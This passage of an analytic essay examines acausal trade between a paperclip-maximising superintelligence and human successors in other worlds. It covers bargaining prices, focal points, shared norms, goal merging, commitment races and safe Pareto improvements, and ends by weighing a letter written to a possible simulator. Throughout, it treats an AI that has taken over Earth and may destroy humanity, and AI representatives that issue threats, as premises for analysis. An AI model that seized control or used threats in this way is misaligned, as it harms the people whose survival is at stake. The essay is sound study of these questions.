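The two sides could also use the same rule and get very different answers, because it depends on figures that neither knows. If the successors believe that *p* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, their Nash price is 36%. They would gain from the trade only at prices below 64%, so they would reject the maximiser's price of 66%. Treutlein assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities about which agents exist, and lists relaxing this assumption as important future work.

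Another problem is deciding who counts as a separate player. Suppose there are ten equally weighted worlds, with successors in one and a maximiser in each of the other nine. If all ten count as separate players, the Nash solution raises the maximiser's gain to the ninth power, and the price rises from 66% to about 93%. The Kalai–Smorodinsky price stays at 63%. Treutlein counts this difference in favour of the Nash solution, because two players who share a goal should get more between them than one player with a different goal, though successors would probably disagree.

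With three or more parties, some may also do better by leaving others out. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players would get 3 each on their own. The Nash solution gives the first two 4.33 each and the third 5.67, although the third has little to offer. The first two could get 5 each by trading only with each other. In another example, the first two players' cooperation harms the third so much that no deal can both satisfy the pair and leave the third as well off as if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using "nobody cooperates" as the disagreement point. Traders across many universes would therefore have to agree on a disagreement point and on who takes part, as well as on a bargaining rule.

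### Focal points

People often coordinate without any formal rule by choosing whatever stands out to everyone. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, which are now known as focal points or Schelling points. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but have not said where or when. If the phone network fails across the city, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon.

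Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, points out that you would be less confident if you had simply lost your phone. Your friend might have sent you directions without knowing that you were guessing. Both of you need to know that you are guessing, know that the other knows it, and so on. Critch also thinks you would be more confident if ten strangers were also trying to meet you, because the most common choice in a large group is easier to predict. More confident people are more willing to make the walk, which makes the meeting even more likely.

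Traders in different universes have no landmarks in common. They share mathematics and perhaps some general facts about how civilisations develop. Several prices could stand out to them:

- Half of the successors' resources, or 50%.
- Halfway between the lowest and highest acceptable prices, or 54%.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky price of 63%.
- The Nash price of 66%.

Zero stands out more than any of these, and giving nothing requires no calculation. Reasoning about focal points could therefore lead both sides to make no deal.

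The friends in Paris also don't care where they meet, as long as they do. A maximiser and human successors are more like Ann and Ben with their $100, because each has a reason to see the division that favours it as the obvious one. More participants would make the most common answer easier to predict, but wouldn't remove this conflict.

### Norms shared by many civilisations

Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that people pay too much attention to trades between two parties. A civilisation could do better by working out what many others value and producing that, since all of them might then reward it. Civilisations could also agree on norms and refuse to trade with those that break them. What is common becomes a focal point for what is desirable, which makes it more common.

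Critch thinks paperclips are a silly thing to value and expects other, similarly simple concepts to matter to far more civilisations. His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Under such a norm, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He argues that norms against a species' own survival are unlikely because most species that exist want to go on existing.

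A norm like this could establish that the maximiser should leave the inhabitants of its world alone. It would not make the maximiser care about them, so the civilisations that support the norm still have to give the maximiser something it values in return.

Each supporter could give much less if there were more supporters. Suppose they have a total weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the maximisers have the rest, and every supporter values sparing people as much as human successors do. The acceptable amount to give for a 1% concession would then be between 1% and 19%, instead of between 9% and 99%. The supporters would still have to choose an amount, but a bad choice would do them less damage.

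Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms. A reviewer of his essay doubted that a maximiser would be kind to humans even if it followed them. A very powerful agent has less to fear from others and so less reason to be nice. The norms might protect only civilisations more advanced than ours, or our treatment of animals might already have marked us as a species that doesn't cooperate. The reviewer added that we may be unable to guess the norms at all, since most civilisations might, for example, hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to us.

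Critch's 2026 essay offers a way to guess which equilibrium would be chosen. He asks how members of all kinds of successful civilisations would answer a moral question if they were all trying to give the most common answer. He thinks they would call stealing "bad". We can easily see how a civilisation benefits from stable expectations about who controls what, but it is hard to imagine one that thrives on the norm that stealing is good. Everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too. He argues similarly that they would call mutually beneficial trade "good".

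If Critch is right, civilisations that want to coordinate have a reason to prefer some deal to none. That reason doesn't help them choose between 9% and 99%, because both sides would benefit from any deal in that range. Critch also distinguishes between recognising a norm and following it, so a maximiser could predict the common answer perfectly and still take the Earth.

The answer may also depend on the wording of the question. A reader of *Schelling Goodness* objected that a civilisation that steals only from outsiders would find "Is stealing bad?" an unnatural question. It would ask about insiders and outsiders separately, and might expect everyone to agree that stealing from outsiders is good. A maximiser could likewise distinguish between killing people whom somebody will trade with it to save and killing people whom nobody will.

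Critch himself describes a case in which weaker reasoners guess wrong. Suppose 10% of civilisations answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% answer "bad" for another simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason too complicated for us to find. We would find only the two simple reasons, see that more civilisations follow the one for "bad", and might answer "bad" while most of the others answered "good". Humans today could make the same mistake about which trade stands out to superintelligences.

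### A joint goal agreed in advance

Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex proposes that superintelligences merge their goals, which is more ambitious than agreeing on a price. In his first example, two superintelligences meet in space, one wanting paperclips and the other thumbtacks. Both know that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single superintelligence that wants a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. He then imagines superintelligences in different universes working out who else probably exists and adopting the average of everyone's goals, so that they no longer need to negotiate each favour separately.

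Oesterheld recommends that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their goals. Treutlein proves that, under fairly general conditions, they miss possible gains if their weights differ. In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and values each unit equally, while Bob has 5 and gets diminishing returns. Under the Nash solution, each of them spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's.

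In the trade model, this means humans should get the same share, *h*, of resources in every world. The maximiser's value is then 1 − *h* and the humans' value is √*h*. Without a deal, these values would be 0.9 and 0.1, so both gain if *h* is between 1% and 10%. The Nash solution gives humans about 4.8% everywhere and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 4.9%. The two rules give almost the same result once the size of the concession is also negotiable, but successors who want the best deal for both sides have to give up about 95% of their own worlds.

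Whether joining the pact is better than staying out depends on how the pact weights the two sides' values, although Alexander writes that joining is always better. If the pact simply adds the two values, the total is highest when humans get 25% of each world. The maximiser then gets 0.75, less than the 0.9 it would get alone, so it shouldn't join. If the pact weights each goal by its owner's strength, 90 to 10, humans get only about 0.3% of each world. Their value is then 0.056 instead of 0.1, so humans shouldn't join. Both sides gain only if the weight on humans is between about 17% and 39%. Treutlein warns of the same problem with rules that put everyone's goals on a common scale before adding them up. In one of his examples, such a rule leads to an outcome in which one player gains 3 and the other loses 1.

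Alexander's reason for giving weaker members extra weight is that, as in the counterfactual mugging, each member could reason as if it did not yet know how strong it would be. Suppose each side thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Each can expect 0.5 without a deal, so both gain from one that gives humans between 25% and 50% of every world. A share of 30%, for example, gives the maximiser 0.7 and humans about 0.55. But a maximiser that already knows *p* is 0.1 would lose 0.2 by joining that deal.

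Stuart Armstrong objected to this kind of agreement in his 2017 LessWrong post *Acausal trade barriers*, comparing it to insurance that arrives too late. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging can profit by committing, before the coin lands, to pay. But no agent can commit to anything before it exists, and it has its own goals from its first moment. Even if it is told that it had an even chance of being created with completely different goals, which it considers stupid, it gains nothing by serving them.

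He allows some exceptions. The agent might gain if it could be a simulation run before the real agent exists, or if a large network of agents enforced the agreement. If worlds where it never existed are real, and it cares what happens in them, it can also trade with their inhabitants in the usual way. This last exception covers a maximiser and human successors in different branches. They can trade on the basis of the weights they actually have, but the stronger side has no reason to act as if it might have been the weaker one.

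### Committing first

Either side might try to settle the terms of the trade by refusing in advance to accept any others. Each party then wants to commit before the other does, and if both commit to incompatible demands, both can lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, described this danger in 2019 as a commitment race.

Suppose the successors can commit to paying no more than 10%, and the maximiser to accepting no less than 98%. If neither commits, they agree on the Nash price of 66%.

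| | Maximiser stays flexible | Maximiser commits to at least 98% |
|---|---|---|
| **Successors stay flexible** | Humans 0.149, maximiser 0.957 | Humans 0.104, maximiser 0.989 |
| **Successors commit to at most 10%** | Humans 0.185, maximiser 0.901 | Humans 0.100, maximiser 0.900 |

The successors gain only 0.004 by giving in if the maximiser has committed, but 0.036 by committing if it is flexible. They should therefore commit unless they are at least 90% sure that the maximiser has. The maximiser should commit unless it is about 97% sure that the successors have. In an equilibrium where each side commits just often enough to leave the other indifferent, there is about an 87% chance that both commit and the deal fails.

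Between separate universes, the side that commits first is the one that settles its policy without waiting to work out the other's, since neither can act earlier in time than the other. A party that thinks carefully about its opponent may discover that the opponent has already committed, and then its best response is to give in. This rewards committing early, when a party knows least about whom it is dealing with and which demands will conflict. Treutlein notes a related difficulty in his own model, where what an agent should believe about the others' actions may depend on how it has committed to respond to them, so it can't always form its beliefs before it chooses.

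Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have proposed a partial remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, for parties who leave the bargaining to representatives such as AI systems. The parties change their representatives' instructions so that, however the bargaining would have gone under the old instructions, nobody ends up worse off and somebody may end up better off.

Suppose the maximiser's representative has orders to cause the harm worth 0.05 if the successors refuse its demands. Under the new instructions, it makes the same demands but does nothing when it would have carried out the threat. If the bargaining fails, humans have 0.1 instead of 0.05 and the maximiser still has 0.9. This works only if the successors' representative keeps bargaining as if the harm were real. If the successors' representative became bolder, the maximiser would do worse than before and would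 have no reason to change its instructions.

The new instructions make failure less terrible but don't determine the price, and the representatives can still end up with no deal. Each side also has to predict that the other has adopted the new instructions. If several such improvements are possible and each side prefers a different one, they also have to coordinate on which one to use.

### Could the letter change the outcome?

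The simplest way for the letter to matter is for the simulator to read it. Miller concedes that this is unlikely. Even if the simulator did read it, it would learn little that it couldn't have worked out itself.

The information the maximiser did get might not help humans. In their letter, Miller and Turchin beg for survival and set no limit on what human successors would give in exchange. A maximiser that took the letter as a guide to the successors' attitude might conclude that they would accept a price close to 99%. Miller and Turchin also ask the simulator to tell them its goals before it shuts the simulation down, and to improve their minds so that they can make a better case. They could then talk with the simulator instead of guessing, but they still couldn't make promises on behalf of successors in another world.

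Even if the letter is never read, it could matter as evidence of what similar people would do, because the price depends on how reliable the successors seem. If sparing humans raises the chance of payment by only 10 percentage points, the maximiser needs a price above 90%. If it raises the chance by 20 points, any price above 45% is enough. Evidence that humans keep such bargains would therefore let the successors pay less.

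But a letter is weak evidence of what the successors would do, because writing one takes only an afternoon, while the trade would require them to give up a large part of everything they own. The few people who write to paperclip maximisers are also not typical. A maximiser that can predict the successors' decision well enough to trade presumably has much better evidence about them than these letters.

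Miller's remark fits best with a third possibility, that talking about a deal makes it stand out. If the idea of giving paperclips in exchange for mercy became a familiar part of human culture, the successors might see it as the natural thing to do, and a maximiser that could predict human culture would expect them to. This might help the two sides reach a deal rather than none. It would have less effect on how many paperclips they settle on, since superintelligent advisers would surely think of the obvious candidates without help from people in 2025.

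A maximiser that predicts much better than the successors might also choose the equilibrium on its own. It could adopt a policy of sparing humans only for 98%, leaving the successors to accept or get nothing. Any terms humans had made salient would then be irrelevant.

Holding out for a larger share works only if the successors can tell what the maximiser's policy is and adjust to it. If they can't, they will offer whatever their own reasoning recommends. Suppose they decide to give 50% to any maximiser that spares humans, and nothing to any other. A maximiser that predicts this correctly gains 0.041 by accepting and nothing by holding out. Being the better predictor can therefore be a disadvantage against a partner too stubborn or too ignorant to respond. The successors would have their own superintelligences, so it isn't clear which side would predict better.

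People today could influence that contest only by shaping what their successors regard as the obvious offer. They would have to name an offer to do that, and the letter doesn't specify how many paperclips anyone should make.
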